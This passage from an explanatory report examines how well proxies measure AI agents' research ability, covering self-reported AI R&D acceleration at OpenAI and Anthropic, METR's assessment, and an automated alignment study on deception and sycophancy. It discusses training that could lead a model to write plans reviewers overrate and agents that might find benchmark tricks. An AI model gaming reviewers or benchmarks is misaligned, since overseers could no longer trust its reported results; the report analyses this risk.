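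As with a judge's errors, a drop in score that was the same for every plan wouldn't distort training. But suppose two plans score 7 and 5 as proposals, and the first loses three points when someone runs it while the second loses none. A reward based on the proposal scores would push the model towards the worse plan. The average scores don't show how often the plans' ranking changes.

This matters for Goel and colleagues' experiment, where experts expected the trained model's plans to give better results in 73.4% of comparisons. Both plans in each comparison came from a model, so the experts may have overrated them equally, but training could also have led the model to write plans that reviewers overrate. Carrying out a random sample of plans from before and after training would help show which is true.

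### What laboratories report about their own research

AI companies have far more experience using agents in real projects than outside researchers do. But outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" to learn about that experience, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures below are self-reported, and neither company published the underlying work for others to grade.

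OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of such tasks, and people intervene in half of the successes. The agents would have succeeded alone on between 30% and 60% of tasks, depending on how many of the interventions were necessary. A benchmark usually measures success without help, so its success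 rate isn't comparable with one that includes successes with help.

OpenAI also found that very little of the text its coding agents produced was high-level planning. This is consistent with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw, but a plan may take far fewer words than the code that implements it, and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

Later that month, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The company based the figure on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the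 company acknowledged that the field has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

A task that Claude leads could still resemble a benchmark task more than an open question, because a person chooses the goal and writes the prompt. The 26% therefore doesn't measure how often Claude chose a direction that proved worthwhile.

Evidence from November depends less on a company's own account. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the findings. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance caused about 80% of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic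 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

On 10 November, Anthropic went further and said it had met a safety policy threshold concerning AI doubling the pace of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. At the end of the month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post).

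Faster progress at Anthropic is consistent with the rejected papers. METR's estimate covers abilities that are easy to measure, and according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A laboratory could speed up a great deal if agents did the engineering and people chose the direction. The size of the speed-up would depend on how much of the laboratory's research consists of improving known scores, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know that share.

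### Alignment research with a measurable target

Some open-ended goals become easier for agents when people attach a score to them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tried this with alignment, or making AI systems behave as intended. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and used public benchmarks as the target. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities.

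The best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvement also appeared on a benchmark held back from the agents, in audits of the model's behaviour over longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These results make it less likely that the agents had only found tricks for particular benchmarks.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. However, the researchers' methods were "one-shot", while the agents optimised against the scores. The result shows that a search guided by measurements can beat a person's first attempt. It is weaker evidence that the agents had better ideas, since the researchers might also have improved their methods after seeing their scores.

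Starting the agents from human ideas did not help either, and the paper suggests that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But people had already given the agents a lot of guidance by deciding which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks without clear criteria that people find hard to supervise. Their results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A deception benchmark, for example, can test only for kinds of deception that its designers thought of. The held-out benchmark and the audits reduce this risk but have the same limitation.

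The accuracy alarm could have had a measurable target too. Someone could have collected real datasets, some with harmful changes and some with harmless ones, and scored each proposed alarm on them. The agent would then have learned much sooner that its method worked poorly on real data. But someone would first have had to decide which changes count as harmful and which datasets represent real use, which is a substantial part of the research.

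### Coverage by stage of research

OpenAI classifies its agents' work with a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scheme divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The table below splits "deciding" into choosing a question and choosing what to continue, because the proxies treat them differently. "Supplied" means the task designer has already done the work, made the decision or fixed the form of the answer. The last column describes Kirgis and colleagues' two main runs.

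| Stage | Replicating a paper | Predicting an outcome | Checkable subtask | Agents on the unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied by the original researchers |
| Designing the study | Partly tested | Supplied | Partly tested | Reasonable first ideas, but poor choices of data |
| Building code and datasets | Tested | Supplied | Tested | Sound code, but small or artificial datasets |
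| Running experiments | Tested | Supplied | Tested | Ran hundreds without help, but left much of the budget unspent |
| Analysing results | Partly tested | Supplied | Partly tested | Drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support |
| Choosing what to continue | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Dropped ideas too early and never started over |
| Communicating findings | Partly tested | Supplied | Supplied | Honest about limitations, but hard to follow |
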